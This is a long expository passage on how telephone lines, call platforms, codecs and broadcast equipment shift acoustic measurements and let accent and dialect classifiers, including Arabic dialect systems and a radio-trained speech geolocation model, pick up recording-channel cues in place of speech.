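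Suppose that a classifier uses only this number and learned it from direct recordings. Suppose also that F1 has a standard deviation of 40 hertz within each accent, about what Kinoshita and Osanai measured for the Japanese /e/. The best threshold is halfway between the two means, at 397 hertz, and the share of British speakers whom the classifier labels correctly is

Φ((397 − British mean) / 40)

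For the Americans, the subtraction runs the other way. Applying the published percentage shifts to both accents, and leaving the spread at 40 hertz, gives:

| Channel | British mean F1 | American mean F1 | British correct | American correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 367 Hz | 427 Hz | 77% | 77% |
| Landline, +5% | 385 Hz | 448 Hz | 61% | 90% |
| Mobile, +29% | 473 Hz | 551 Hz | 3% | over 99% |
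| Mobile, −3.6% (Japanese /i/) | 354 Hz | 412 Hz | 86% | 64% |

The landline shifts the British vowel by only 18 hertz, less than a third of the difference between the accents, but this lowers recall for British speakers by 16 points. UAR falls only from 77% to 76% because recall for the Americans rises almost as much. A rise of about 8% is enough to put the average British vowel above the threshold. The landline effect on *kit* is probably larger than 5%, since the 5% figure is an average that includes a vowel that did not move.

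A classifier that also used F2 would be somewhat less likely to confuse the two accents. In this vowel, F2 averaged 1,757 hertz for the British men in Deterding's study and 2,034 hertz for the American men in Hillenbrand's. Byrne and Foulkes found that F2 changed little over the phone, so a British vowel whose F1 had risen by 29% would not closely resemble the vowel of either accent.

The mobile row also shows that a large shift does not necessarily destroy information. The two means are 77 hertz apart instead of 60, and a threshold at 512 hertz would separate the accents as well as before. The errors come from applying the old threshold to the new recordings.

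If a telephone line multiplies all of a speaker's F1 values by 1.29, the ratio between the F1 values of any two vowels stays the same, so the line neither merges distinct vowels nor separates merged ones. A model that compares each vowel with the speaker's other vowels could therefore give the same answer as it would for the unaltered speech.

However, it would have to treat F1 separately. Chen and colleagues describe a common adjustment for vocal tract size that rescales F1 and F2 together so that their joint average, on a logarithmic scale, is the same for every speaker. If only F1 rises by 29%, this average rises by a factor of √1.29, or about 14%. After the adjustment, F1 is still 14% too high and F2 has become 12% too low.

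*Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) describes a more direct way to check whether contrasts survive processing. A program takes two examples of one vowel and one of another, all from the same speaker, and checks whether the matching pair is closer together. It first divides F1, F2 and F3 by their sum, so uneven shifts would affect the result but multiplying all three by the same factor would not.

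### Call platforms and formant trackers

Real channels shift vowels unevenly. In Künzel's study, landline transmission raised the F1 of close vowels but left that of /a/ unchanged, which narrows the vowels' F1 range. Recording devices and internet calls have less regular effects.

Sanker, Babinski and colleagues (2021), in *(Don't) try this at home!*, used six devices at once to record three women, two North American and one Australian, reading 94 words in a fixed sentence. They then played the version from a professional recorder through Zoom, Skype, Facebook Messenger and Cleanfeed, a platform for podcasters. Compared with that recorder, F1 averaged 26 hertz lower on an iPhone, and F2 averaged 145 hertz higher on an iPad. Messenger lowered F1 by 30 hertz and raised F2 by 91.

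Zoom had no significant effect on either average, but Sanker and colleagues found that programs overestimated the formants of some vowels and underestimated those of others, so the errors partly cancelled. They consider such inconsistent errors more harmful than a steady shift, because they can hide or exaggerate a contrast. On many of the devices, the F2 of *oo* was very high, which makes the vowel look fronted. Many English accents do have a fronted *oo*, so these recordings could make speakers appear to have this feature when they don't. The direction of the error also varies with the equipment. The Mino, a pocket video camera tested in *For the Record*, raised F1 for most vowels and pushed front and back vowels apart.

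In *Remote sociophonetic data collection*, Freeman and De Decker (2021) tested Zoom, Skype and Microsoft Teams on identical iPads in a sound booth, with a woman from Oklahoma and a man from the western United States. All three apps preserved the general arrangement of the vowels, but absolute frequencies shifted, mostly between 750 and 1,500 hertz, which affected the low and back vowels. Teams was the most accurate app for the woman and Skype for the man, and each was the least accurate for the other speaker.

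One of their measurements concerns the word *cull*, which some Americans pronounce almost like *coal*. On the professional recorder, Zoom and Teams, the woman appeared to do this. On Skype and an iPad without a call app, her vowel moved part of the way towards *cool*. A dialectologist could therefore describe her accent differently depending on the recording, although she said each word only once.

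Sanker's device statistics come from two speakers, because one recording failed, and Freeman and De Decker also used two. The experiments show that shifts happen, but the measured values would be a poor basis for correcting anyone else's recordings.

Some of the shifts come from the measuring software. A formant tracker looks for a set number of peaks in the spectrum. If a codec blurs one, the tracker may pick the next peak instead and be off by hundreds of hertz. Freeman and De Decker had to correct five obvious outliers per speaker on the professional recorder, but 13 and 17 on Teams. Surprisingly, recordings sent over a deliberately weak wireless connection had only two to four.

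Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured the same clips before and after coding. They study synthetic speech, so they express each shift as a percentage of the difference between human and synthetic voices, which is 113 hertz for mean F1. For most of their F1 measures, the streaming codecs MP3 and AAC caused shifts of 1% to 10% of that difference. G.711, the telephone codec, caused shifts of 13% to 51%.

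Merely converting the clips to 8,000 samples a second and back also changed mean F1, even though this removes only sound near and above 4,000 hertz, far above F1. A plausible cause is that the formant tracker was searching for five formants below 5,500 hertz, and the top of that range was now empty.

### Fricatives, stops and weak consonants

Fricatives such as *s*, *sh* and *f* consist of noise, and listeners tell them apart partly by where the noise lies in the spectrum. Phoneticians summarise this as the centre of gravity, the average frequency weighted by energy. *Hello, who is this?*, a paper on identifying speakers from wiretaps, points out that *s*-like sounds peak above the upper limit of most telephone filters.

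In a simplified case, an *s* has 10% of its energy at 3,000 hertz and 90% at 6,000, and a *sh* has 70% at 3,000 and 30% at 5,000. Their centres of gravity are 5,700 and 3,600 hertz. A telephone line that carries nothing above 3,400 hertz removes this difference, because both centres fall to 3,000. Differences in loudness and in the neighbouring vowels may still separate the two sounds.

Most speakers in Spain pronounce *caza* ("hunt") with a *th* and *casa* ("house") with an *s*, whereas Latin Americans use an *s* in both. A narrowband telephone line removes much of the high-frequency energy that distinguishes *s* from *th*, so it could make a Spaniard's two consonants sound more alike and the accent harder to tell from a Latin American one.

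Call software can have a similar effect without a telephone line. In Sanker and colleagues' recordings, Messenger lowered the centre of gravity of fricatives by about 900 hertz, and the measured difference between *s* and *sh* disappeared. A laptop's built-in microphone raised the centre of gravity by nearly 1,200 hertz and exaggerated the difference. The team had converted every file to 16,000 samples a second, so the file format cannot explain either result.

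Stops such as *p*, *t* and *k* are more affected by room reverberation. A *t* between vowels begins with a brief closure, during which little or no sound leaves the mouth, and ends in a burst. Reverberation fills the closure with the remains of the previous vowel. Reverberation time is the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. If it is 300 milliseconds, the vowel fades by only 10 decibels during a 50-millisecond closure and still has a tenth of its energy at the end. If it is 100 milliseconds, the vowel fades by 30 decibels, to a thousandth of its energy. In the more reverberant room, the full British *t* in *lotus* may lose much of the silence that helps distinguish it from the American tap. This is a prediction from acoustics. Freeman and De Decker worked in a sound booth and Sanker and colleagues in one quiet room, so neither team tested it.

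Noise suppression can remove consonants such as *h* and *f*, which are quiet and sound much like background noise. If it deletes the *h* of *house*, the result resembles the speech of the many people in England who drop that sound.

Sanker and colleagues found changes in timing, though they did not count deleted consonants. The Zoom version had by far the highest signal-to-noise ratio, well above that of the recording they had fed into it. Its consonants measured 11 milliseconds shorter and its vowels 32 milliseconds longer. The team suspects that filtering out the noise led the alignment software to place the boundaries between sounds differently. Vowel length is an accent cue, so a recording that sounds cleaner can be less accurate. They also suggest that noise suppressors trained mostly on English may do more damage to sounds that English lacks, but this has not been tested.

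### From a shifted measurement to a changed answer

None of these measurements shows that a trained classifier would predict a different accent. A Whisper-based classifier takes mel bands as input, not formants, so formant-tracking errors need not affect it. It may have learned how vowels sound on the telephone as well as in the studio, or it may rely on words and rhythms that the line preserves. It may also react to changes that formant measurements miss. Comparing its predictions for the same clip before and after the channel would show whether the channel changes them.

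The closest published test is a by-product of work on accent conversion. In *FAC-FACodec*, Halychanskyi, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) passed recordings from L2-ARCTIC through a neural codec, which compresses speech with a trained network, and decoded them without converting the accent. A 16-accent classifier then estimated the probability that each recording was American English. Averaged over six first languages, this probability rose by only 0.7 percentage points, but it rose by 7.9 points for Vietnamese speakers and 4.3 for Hindi speakers, and fell by 5.6 for Arabic speakers. Halychanskyi and colleagues suggest that the codec shifts pronunciation towards the accents in its own training data. The scores alone don't show whether the classifier was reacting to pronunciation or to some other trace of the codec, and the paper does not report how many clips received a new label.

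Neural codecs differ in how much accent information they keep in a form that simple classifiers can use. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), such classifiers used the codecs' internal representations to tell American from British speech. Their F-score, which combines precision and recall, was about 80% for EnCodec and 92% for SpeechTokenizer. Raising EnCodec's bitrate from 1.5 to 12 kilobits a second did not improve its score. Because the classifiers learned from each codec's own representations, these scores do not show how well an existing accent recogniser would work on decoded audio.

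Okocha and Grant (2026), in *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, ran three collections of African speech through seven neural codecs, but scored speech recognition and speaker verification, not accent recognition. *Voxlect* (2025), a benchmark of dialect classifiers in 11 language groups, added noise to test recordings at signal-to-noise ratios of 25, 15 and 5 decibels. Its two best models lost relatively little at 25 and 15 decibels. At 5 decibels, the one built on a language identification model lost significantly more than the one built on Whisper. Both had trained with the same kind of noise at 3 to 30 decibels, so the test noise was within the range they had trained on. The benchmark reports only how much scores fell, not which dialects the misclassified speakers were assigned to.

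No published study appears to have sent accented clips through a telephone line or call platform and reported how often this changes a trained recogniser's output, and to which accent.

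## Identifying Arabic dialects from silence

The best-documented case of recording conditions that reveal a dialect comes from Arabic telephone calls. Around 2010, several teams trained recognisers for Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf Arabic on calls from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a distributor of speech collections. The scores were high for varieties of a single language. Biadsy, Hirschberg and Habash (2009), in *Spoken Arabic Dialect Identification Using Phonotactic Modeling*, labelled 78.5% of 30-second samples correctly. Bořil, Sangwan and Hansen (2012), in *Arabic dialect identification*, trained a classifier on the pauses in the calls to find out where such scores came from.

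### Four dialects from separate projects

The Egyptian calls were the oldest. *CALLHOME Egyptian Arabic Speech* (Canavan, Zipperlen and Graff, 1997) contains 120 calls from North America to people overseas, mostly the callers' relatives and close friends. *CALLFRIEND Egyptian Arabic* (Canavan and Zipperlen, 1996) adds 60 calls within the United States and Canada. The Levantine calls came from a later LDC project, documented in *Arabic CTS Levantine Fisher Training Data Set 3, Speech* (Maamouri and Jin, 2005). A computer phoned most of the participants and connected them with someone they typically did not know, to talk about an assigned topic. The Australian company Appen collected the Gulf and Iraqi calls in 2003 and 2004, according to its *Gulf Arabic Conversational Telephone Speech* (2006) and *Iraqi Arabic Conversational Telephone Speech* (2006).

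The codec also varied with the dialect. Appen's files are in A-law, and the Egyptian and Levantine files are in mu-law. The two codecs round very quiet sounds differently, so this difference alone might separate Appen's two dialects from Egyptian and Levantine.

The earlier teams knew of the general danger. In 2009, Biadsy and colleagues stressed that all the recordings should come from similar acoustic conditions, and believed that these four collections did. Akbacak, Vergyri and colleagues were more doubtful in *Effective Arabic dialect classification using diverse phonotactic models* (2011). According to Bořil and colleagues, the 2011 team noted that the Egyptian calls were older and might have a different channel, but kept them to compare their results with those of earlier studies.

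### The same classifier on speech and on silence

Bořil and colleagues separated speech from silence with an energy threshold that adapted to the range between loud and quiet moments. They extended every stretch of detected speech by 0.4 seconds on each side to avoid cutting off quiet consonants, and joined the stretches into chunks of about 11 seconds. The speech chunks therefore include some silence, but the silence chunks should contain very little speech.

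For each 25-millisecond window, they computed 13 cepstral coefficients, the rate at which each was changing, and the rate at which that rate was changing. This gives a list of 39 numbers, x_t, for window t. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to each dialect. Such a model describes a cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, here 32 of them:

p(x_t | d) = Σₘ w_dm · N(x_t; μ_dm, Σ_dm)

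N is the normal distribution, and each cluster m of dialect d has its own centre μ, spread Σ and weight w. To label a chunk, the classifier adds up the logarithms over all its windows and picks the dialect with the highest total:

score(d) = Σ_t log p(x_t | d)

The total does not depend on the order of the windows, so the model can represent which short-term spectra are common in a dialect, but not words or sequences of sounds.

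Bořil and colleagues trained one set of models on speech and another on silence, and tested both on calls that they had kept out of training. The classifier labelled these shares of the chunks correctly:

| Dialect | Speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| Iraqi | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| Levantine | 74.0% | 85.9% |
| Egyptian | 99.7% | 100% |
| Average | 82.0% | 83.3% |

The bottom row is the UAR, for which chance is 25% with four dialects. The classifier given no speech did as well as the one given speech. Its slight advantage means little, because the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, as large as the difference itself, even if all the chunks were independent. Chunks from the same call are not independent.

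The test contained 662 silence chunks from Appen's Gulf and Iraqi collections. The classifier labelled every one as Gulf or Iraqi, so it never confused an Appen recording with one from another source. Of its 200 errors on silence, 174 were confusions between the two Appen collections. It still told them apart 74% of the time, perhaps because the callers used different national telephone networks.

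### Equalising the average spectra

To see what the classifier might be using, Bořil and colleagues averaged the logarithmic spectra of the silent windows in each collection, excluding windows with no signal at some frequency, such as those containing digital silence. The four average curves differed in shape and overall level, with very little spread around each. Bořil and colleagues interpreted the curves as the channels of the four collections.

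That interpretation needs care because a recording without speech contains only noise, so the curve reflects both the telephone line and the typical spectrum of the background noise. A collection with a lot of low-frequency hum would have a raised curve at low frequencies even if its telephones were the same as those in the other collections.

They next tried to make the collections sound alike. Write A_c(f) for the average log amplitude of collection c at frequency f. The procedure had four steps:

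1. Choose the Iraqi curve as the target and compute the difference A_c(f) − A_Iraqi(f) for each collection.
2. Split every recording into short overlapping windows and measure the amplitude |Y(k, f)| of each frequency in each window.
3. Divide the amplitudes by the collection's difference from the target: |Y′(k, f)| = |Y(k, f)| / exp(A_c(f) − A_Iraqi(f)).
4. Keep the original phases, convert the windows back into sound and add them together.

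For instance, if Gulf silence is typically twice as strong as Iraqi silence at some frequency, the procedure halves the strength at that frequency in every Gulf window, including those with speech. The Iraqi recordings went through the same steps, even though their difference from Iraqi silence is zero, so that the processing itself would not distinguish them from the other recordings.

The average curves moved towards the Iraqi one. In an informal listening test, the team heard no distortion, but the voices sounded as if they came from different microphones or loudspeakers than before. Yet when the team repeated the silence experiment on the processed recordings, accuracy was about the same. Cepstral mean normalisation, a standard technique that subtracts each coefficient's average, gave comparable results on the original silence.

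The first cepstral coefficient, which roughly measures the balance between low and high frequencies, helps explain this. Bořil and colleagues plotted its values in 100 silence chunks per dialect. After the processing, the four distributions had the same mean but very different shapes. Suppose the coefficient has a mean of zero in two collections, but stays between −1 and 1 in one and ranges from −10 to 10 in the other. Correcting the mean would change nothing, and a single window with a value of 10 would identify the second collection.

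Much smaller differences can also be enough, because the classifier adds its scores over many windows. If the correct model's log-probability is higher by an average of 0.01 per window, its total over 1,000 windows, or ten seconds, is higher by 10. That would mean odds of about 22,000 to 1 if the windows were independent, but neighbouring windows overlap, so the real evidence is weaker.

Bořil and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to noise in the calls, which included irregular electrical bursts and sounds from handling the phone. Suppressors designed for steady noise might not remove these. The codec may also contribute. The sound in a quiet pause may span only a few of the codec's quantization steps, and adjusting the average spectrum does not undo the rounding. The experiment did not separate these causes.

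### A collection recorded in one effort

As a comparison, the team used the Pan-Arabic corpus, provided by their sponsor. It has 100 speakers from each of five places, with equal numbers of men and women. The speakers talked in pairs, each wearing a lapel microphone. To match the four-way task, the team left out the United Arab Emirates and trained the same kind of classifier on silence from the Egyptian, Iraqi, Palestinian and Syrian recordings. Its accuracy was 24.7%, almost exactly chance, and the average spectra of the silences were much closer together.

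This result also makes it less likely that faint speech in the pauses explains the high scores on the telephone calls. A telephone line can return an echo of the other party, who speaks the same dialect. But a lapel microphone can also pick up the other person, and any such leakage in the Pan-Arabic recordings did not help identify the dialect.

Bořil and colleagues also tested a system that should depend more on language. A phone recogniser transcribes each chunk as a string of consonants and vowels. The system counts how often each pair of sounds occurs, and a separate classifier for each dialect uses the counts to decide whether the chunk is in that dialect. The team tried nine phone recognisers, none of them for Arabic, and averaged the EER over the four dialects.

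The best recogniser for the telephone calls was the English one, with an EER of 7.7%. For the Pan-Arabic corpus it was the Japanese one, with 31.0%. The team then simplified the counts by replacing every non-zero frequency with the same constant, so that only the presence or absence of a pair mattered. This reduced the errors in both collections and made the Hindi recogniser the best for the Pan-Arabic corpus:

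| Phone recogniser | LDC telephone calls, EER | Pan-Arabic corpus, EER |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.8% | 33.3% |
| Hindi | 13.8% | 29.4% |
| Average of all nine | 14.5% | 32.3% |

The Egyptian results differed most between the two collections. With the best recogniser for each collection, the EER for Egyptian was 2.3% on the telephone calls, by far the lowest of the four dialects, but 30.7% in the Pan-Arabic corpus, the highest of the four. If Egyptian were easy to recognise because of its pronunciation, at least some of that advantage would probably have carried over.

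Recording conditions can affect such a system even though its input is a string of sounds. If noise on one dialect's calls makes the recogniser write down a false *s*, pairs with *s* become more frequent in that dialect's transcripts. The speech chunks also included 0.4 seconds of silence around each stretch of speech, which the recogniser had to transcribe. This might be why the English recogniser had about half the error of the next best one on the telephone calls but ranked only fifth on the Pan-Arabic recordings, though the paper does not investigate it.

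### What the silence result implies for earlier systems

Bořil and colleagues conclude that the telephone collections contain strong non-linguistic cues to where the recordings came from. The silence experiment supports this well, since it shows that the recording conditions are sufficient to predict the dialect label. It does not show whether a system trained on the speech also used those conditions, because nobody changed the background of a call and checked whether the predicted dialect changed with it.

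The comparison of EERs is suggestive, but the two collections differ in several other ways. The team had about 95 hours of telephone calls for training and 41 hours of Pan-Arabic speech. The Pan-Arabic task included both Palestinian and Syrian speakers, whom the telephone collections would have grouped together as Levantine. People also talk differently to relatives on the phone than in a recording session. According to Biadsy and colleagues' 2009 description, the phone recognisers for at least six of the nine languages were trained on telephone speech, so they may have worked less well on recordings from lapel microphones. Any of these differences could make the Pan-Arabic task harder, so recording conditions probably don't explain all of the gap of more than 20 points.

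An error pattern that makes linguistic sense does not prove that a system has learned the dialects. In the 2009 results for 30-second samples, Biadsy and colleagues' system was best at recognising Egyptian, followed by Levantine, Gulf and Iraqi, and it confused Gulf and Iraqi most often. They pointed out that some linguists treat Iraqi as a subdialect of Gulf. There are good linguistic reasons for this ranking. Gulf and Iraqi speakers have a *g* in words such as *ṭarīg* ("road"), where Egyptian and Levantine speakers have a glottal stop, and Egyptians say *gamīl* ("handsome") where the others begin the word with a *j*- or *y*-like sound. But the silence classifier's accuracy on the four dialects followed the same order, and it also confused Gulf and Iraqi most often.

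Some of the earlier systems also used different Levantine data. Akbacak and colleagues took theirs from Appen's *Levantine Arabic Conversational Telephone Speech* (2007), which is in A-law like the company's other two collections. Bořil and colleagues assumed that their findings would still apply, since three of the four dialects came from the same sources. That assumption seems safe for Egyptian, but the silence in Appen's Levantine calls may have been less distinctive, and Bořil and colleagues did not test this.

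Biadsy, Soltau and colleagues (2010), in *Discriminative Phonotactics for Dialect Recognition Using Context-Dependent Phone Classifiers*, had already tried to limit the problem. They used Appen's recordings for all three non-Egyptian dialects and balanced each test set by sex and by mobile and landline calls. For Egyptian, they trained on CALLHOME and tested on CALLFRIEND. Both are mu-law collections that the LDC made in the 1990s with callers in North America, so using separate corpora is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Their EER was 6.0% for all four dialects and 10.5% without Egyptian. They acknowledged that recording conditions might have inflated the Egyptian results, but also mentioned that Egyptian has distinctive syllables and that most of the Egyptian speakers used the Cairo variety.

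One result in the 2010 paper suggests that the system may have used the channel. The paper reports separate classifiers trained to tell two dialects apart from a single instance of a sound. *Sh* was the best sound for separating Egyptian from Gulf, with 80.2% accuracy against 50% for guessing. It also ranked first for Levantine and Iraqi, and second for Gulf and Iraqi. Yet *sh* is absent from the 2009 paper's long list of sounds that differ between the dialects. Much of its energy is near the top of the telephone band, where small differences between lines are likely to matter. The explanation could also be linguistic, because Gulf and Iraqi speakers use *ch* in some words and the phone recogniser, which had no separate category for it, may have counted some instances as *sh*.

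### North African varieties from one telephone platform

*MAGLIC*, by Jones, Walker and colleagues, describes a more recent collection that avoids the most obvious flaw of the LDC calls. Its 631 calls, in Algerian, Libyan and Tunisian Arabic and North African French, all passed through a single recording platform in Tunis. The team recruited people with many acquaintances, who phoned friends and relatives and let them do most of the talking. The tests used only the recipient's side of each call, and no recipient was supposed to appear twice.

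The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used these calls in a 2022 evaluation of language recognition, along with recordings of ten other African languages and varieties. Lee, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) report in *The 2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation* that even the four leading systems tended to confuse the three Arabic varieties. French was easier for the systems, although it came through the same platform. One would expect this if the shared platform had removed the easiest channel cues and left the systems to rely on language.

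Human listeners seemed to have no such trouble. Jones and colleagues asked native speakers of each Arabic variety, and fluent speakers of the French variety, whether all the speech in a segment was in "their" language. When two listeners judged the same segment, they agreed in every case but one, where one of them found too little speech to decide. All the listeners also rejected every distractor, a segment from another language or variety. Jones and colleagues conclude that people can reliably distinguish the varieties and that the systems have room to improve.

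The comparison favours the listeners, though. They heard at least 30 seconds of speech per segment, while the systems had between 3 and 35 seconds. The listeners could also use words, place names and topics as well as pronunciation. Most of the segments were in the listener's own variety, and the paper gives neither the number of distractors nor their languages. If some were in French, for example, rejecting them would not show that an Algerian can recognise Libyan Arabic. A fair test would give people and systems the same short segments and ask both to choose among the three varieties.

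Length is probably only part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues found that errors fell until a segment contained 15 to 20 seconds of speech and then levelled off. A shortage of training data may matter more. The official development set had 300 segments per variety, taken from only 30 recordings. Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in Language Recognition in Low Resource African Languages*, found that their most flexible classifiers did best on this set and worst in the final evaluation, which suggests that the classifiers had adapted too closely to a few speakers.

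The systems also depended heavily on examples from the same collections. In *Description and Analysis of ABC Submission to NIST LRE 2022*, Matějka, Silnova and colleagues (2023) trained the last stage of one system on data from other sources in the same 14 languages. Its error cost was 0.736, compared with 0.152 when they used NIST's development set. They suspected that their embeddings were not robust to channel changes, or that their substitute data were too different in other ways.

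A single platform doesn't guarantee that the channel is unrelated to dialect. Callers could connect by mobile or landline, and each variety depended on only 10 to 19 active recruiters, whose friends may have shared a region or a network. A classifier trained on the pauses would show whether any cue remains. No such test on MAGLIC seems to have been published, but the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2022 NIST Language Recognition Evaluation Test and Development Sets* (2026) includes the segments and correct answers needed to run one.

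Language still correlated with collection across the whole evaluation. Besides the calls from Tunis, NIST used telephone and broadcast recordings from a South African collection and broadcasts from an Ethiopian one. Each group of languages that Lee and colleagues list as easily confused comes from a single collection, although the languages in each group are also closely related. Oromo and Tigrinya, the only two languages from the Ethiopian collection, were the easiest to recognise.

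Dey, Sahidullah and Saha (2025), in *IITKGP-ABSP Submission to LRE22*, tested a Gaussian mixture system similar to the one Bořil and colleagues had used on silence, but larger. Its EER was zero for Oromo and 0.07% for Tigrinya, but 22% for Tunisian, 28% for Algerian and 42% for Libyan Arabic. The system discarded pauses and subtracted the average from the cepstral coefficients. The test was small, with 50 segments from five recordings per language. Since Oromo and Tigrinya came from the same collection, its general characteristics cannot explain how the system distinguished them. Differences between broadcasters might explain it, if the Oromo and Tigrinya programmes came from different studios.

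## When a broadcast station stands in for a region

Most voices on a broadcast station pass through the same microphones, processors, transmitters and codecs before a researcher downloads the recording. A researcher who labels every clip with the station's location therefore gives the same label to the local accent and the station's equipment.

### From the studio to the archive

In the studio, the speaker sits close to a good microphone in a room with little reverberation. The station then equalises the sound, strengthening some frequency bands and weakening others. Equalisation is a filter, so it is part of h in the recording equation.

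Dynamic range compression does not fit the equation, because it treats loud sounds differently from quiet ones. A compressor with a ratio of 4 to 1 reduces a syllable 12 decibels above its threshold to 3 decibels above it. If the station then turns everything up by 9 decibels, the syllable returns to its original level, but breaths and studio hum become 9 decibels louder. *ARCADE* (Nacar, Sibaee and colleagues, 2026) reports an average dynamic range of about 16 decibels in clips of Arabic radio, which is consistent with this kind of compression.

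Some voices reach the studio by telephone. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Broadcast Narrow Band Speech* mentions listeners' calls, interviews with pundits and some correspondents' reports. Both the telephone line and the station affect how these voices sound.

The last steps are transmission and storage. Jones, Strassel and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-language Speech Collection for NIST LRE*, recorded satellite channels that were compressed with an older relative of MP3 at 64 to 192 kilobits a second. They counted CNN from Comcast and CNN from Verizon FiOS as separate sources because the two television providers may change the sound differently. An internet archive can compress audio much more. The Voice of America recordings in Plchot, Hubeika and colleagues' *Acquisition of Telephone Data from Radio Broadcasts with Applications to Language Recognition* were MP3 files at 24 kilobits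 a second.

If a town has only one station in the collection, a model that recognises the station's sound can identify the town. A speaker-disjoint split leaves this cue in place. Testing on stations absent from the training data only partly removes it, since neighbouring stations may belong to one network, relay the same programmes or use the same streaming company.

### Locating speech from radio streams

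The largest experiment with station labels is *Where are you from?* (Foley, Wiesner and colleagues, 2024), which presents a model that estimates where on Earth a speaker comes from. The team recorded 30-second clips from stations listed on radio.garden, a website that plays live radio from around the world. Its users supply each station's coordinates. After discarding music and silence, the team had 3,748 hours of speech. They reasoned that an FM signal travels only about 70 kilometres, so most people near a station should at least understand what it broadcasts.

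Their model starts from a pretrained speech network, which turns the clip into a sequence of embeddings. Attention pooling then combines these into one. It gives each time step t a weight α_t, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes the weighted average of the vectors v_t:

h̄ = Σ_t α_t v_t

A linear layer converts h̄ into a point in three dimensions, and the model moves this point to the nearest place on the surface of a globe. Training minimises the distance to the station. For a predicted latitude φ and longitude λ, and true values φ* and λ*, the distance in kilometres is

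6,378.1 × arccos(sin φ sin φ* + cos φ cos φ* cos(λ − λ*))

Foley and colleagues kept 50 stations out of training, with about four and a half hours of speech. Their second test used FLEURS, a collection in which native speakers read out sentences that originally came from Wikipedia. FLEURS gives each speaker's language but not their home, so the team chose 11 languages and assigned one point on the map to each. The average errors were:

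| Pretrained network | Held-out radio | FLEURS, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| XLSR-53 | 3,248 km | 2,253 km |
| XLS-R | 2,893 km | 2,509 km |
| MMS, 300 million parameters | 2,614 km | 741 km |
| MMS, 1 billion parameters | 2,355 km | 627 km |
| Random training locations | 8,624 km | 8,624 km |

The bottom row is the average distance between two locations picked at random from the training data. The largest model's error was far smaller on both tests. Its radio error is nearly four times its FLEURS error, partly because the radio labels are less reliable. An American may appear regularly on Australian news, and some cities have stations for immigrants. A model that correctly recognised such a speaker's origin would be marked wrong. However, the team used the 50 stations to tune the model and decide when to stop training, which tends to make the radio error slightly lower than it would be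 on new stations.

### Attention to speech is not attention to accent

Foley and colleagues argue, partly from the attention weights, that the model relies on speech and not on channel artefacts. They propose that high weights on silence would indicate a channel cue, while high weights on particular speech sounds would indicate a linguistic one. In the example they show, the weights are zero before and after the sentence and between words.

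This is weak evidence, because the channel is in the speech too. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vector for each time step is the sum of a part s_t that depends on what the speaker is saying and a part c that depends on the channel and stays the same throughout. The pooled vector is then

h̄ = Σ_t α_t (s_t + c) = Σ_t α_t s_t + c

The weights add up to 1, so c remains in full whichever moments the model selects. A model that depended entirely on c could therefore put all its weight on vowels. Vowels might even work better than pauses for this, because a filter leaves little trace in a quiet studio's pauses, which contain hardly any sound.

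Another difficulty is that the pretrained networks' layers exchange information between time steps, so the vector for a vowel can include information from the pause before it. The example also comes from FLEURS, where the station cues are absent, rather than from the radio recordings, where the model could have used them.

The FLEURS scores are better evidence. FLEURS speakers did not read their sentences through the equipment of local radio stations, so a rule that linked a certain codec to Peru would be useless there. A model that had learned only such rules should have done about as badly as random guessing, but the largest model's error was only 7% of the error from random guessing. Training on radio had clearly taught the model a lot about languages. When Foley and colleagues used a geolocation model as the starting point for a language classifier and trained it further on ten minutes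 of FLEURS speech per language, it reached 86% accuracy on the 11 languages, compared with 14% when they started from the original MMS network.

However, distinguishing Polish from Japanese is much easier than distinguishing two accents of Polish. The average error of 627 kilometres is about the distance from Algiers to Tunis, and the test could not detect a finer ability even if the model had one. For example, the test assigns all Latin American Spanish to a single point in Peru, so correctly placing a Mexican speaker in Mexico City would count as an error of roughly 4,000 kilometres.

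A model can also pass this test while using the channel. In the two-cue calculation, the channel dominated because the linguistic cue was weak. The linguistic cue is strong between unrelated languages, so the same model could use language to identify the country and the channel to choose a town within it.

The table gives some indication that radio scores partly reflect something other than language. Replacing XLS-R with the MMS network of the same size lowered the radio error by 10% but the FLEURS error by 70%. Two models can therefore perform almost equally well on unfamiliar stations and very differently on other recordings. Foley and colleagues attribute the improvement to the additional languages in MMS's training data. They also suggest that XLS-R may be biased towards European languages or the sound of the European Parliament recordings that make up much of its training data. They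 did not test these explanations separately.

They also tried treating location as a choice among 9,449 places. With the smaller MMS network, this raised the FLEURS error from 741 to 1,848 kilometres. They suspect that the audio contains little to distinguish neighbouring places where people speak almost identically. Where the speech is identical, only the equipment and the individual presenters may differ, and training a model to pick the exact place would reward it for using those differences. This would explain the poorer transfer, but so would the difficulty of the task.

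Later work has moved away from station labels. *Geolocation-Aware Robust Spoken Language Identification* (2025) trains its model to predict a location for each language, so stations that broadcast in the same language at least share a target. *PRiSM* (2026), a benchmark of speech models, includes a geolocation test on Vaani, a collection of speech from India. It prompts the model to act as an expert dialectologist and use dialect features, but this doesn't guarantee that the model uses only those features.

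### Telephone calls cut out of broadcasts

Language recognition researchers had faced a similar problem years earlier. Their tests used telephone calls, but for many languages they had few calls to train on. Radio stations air phone calls every day, so Plchot and colleagues tried to extract Thai calls from broadcasts.

Their detector splits the audio into 32-millisecond slices and measures the band from 2,350 to 4,600 hertz, whose middle is close to the telephone's upper limit. It standardises the values in the band, then compares the sums of the lower and upper halves. Relatively little energy in the upper half indicates a telephone call. The detector found 10 hours of calls in about 250 hours of Voice of America radio.

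The team then trained one Thai model on these 10 hours and another on only 1.45 hours of ordinary telephone speech. In a test on telephone calls, the radio model had a detection cost (a weighted sum of misses and false alarms) of 11.61, against 7.81 for the other. A correction for channel differences reduced the costs to 6.05 and 3.93, which still left the radio model's cost about 50% higher despite its having seven times as much training data. The radio calls may also have contained fewer speakers, but the team did not investigate this.

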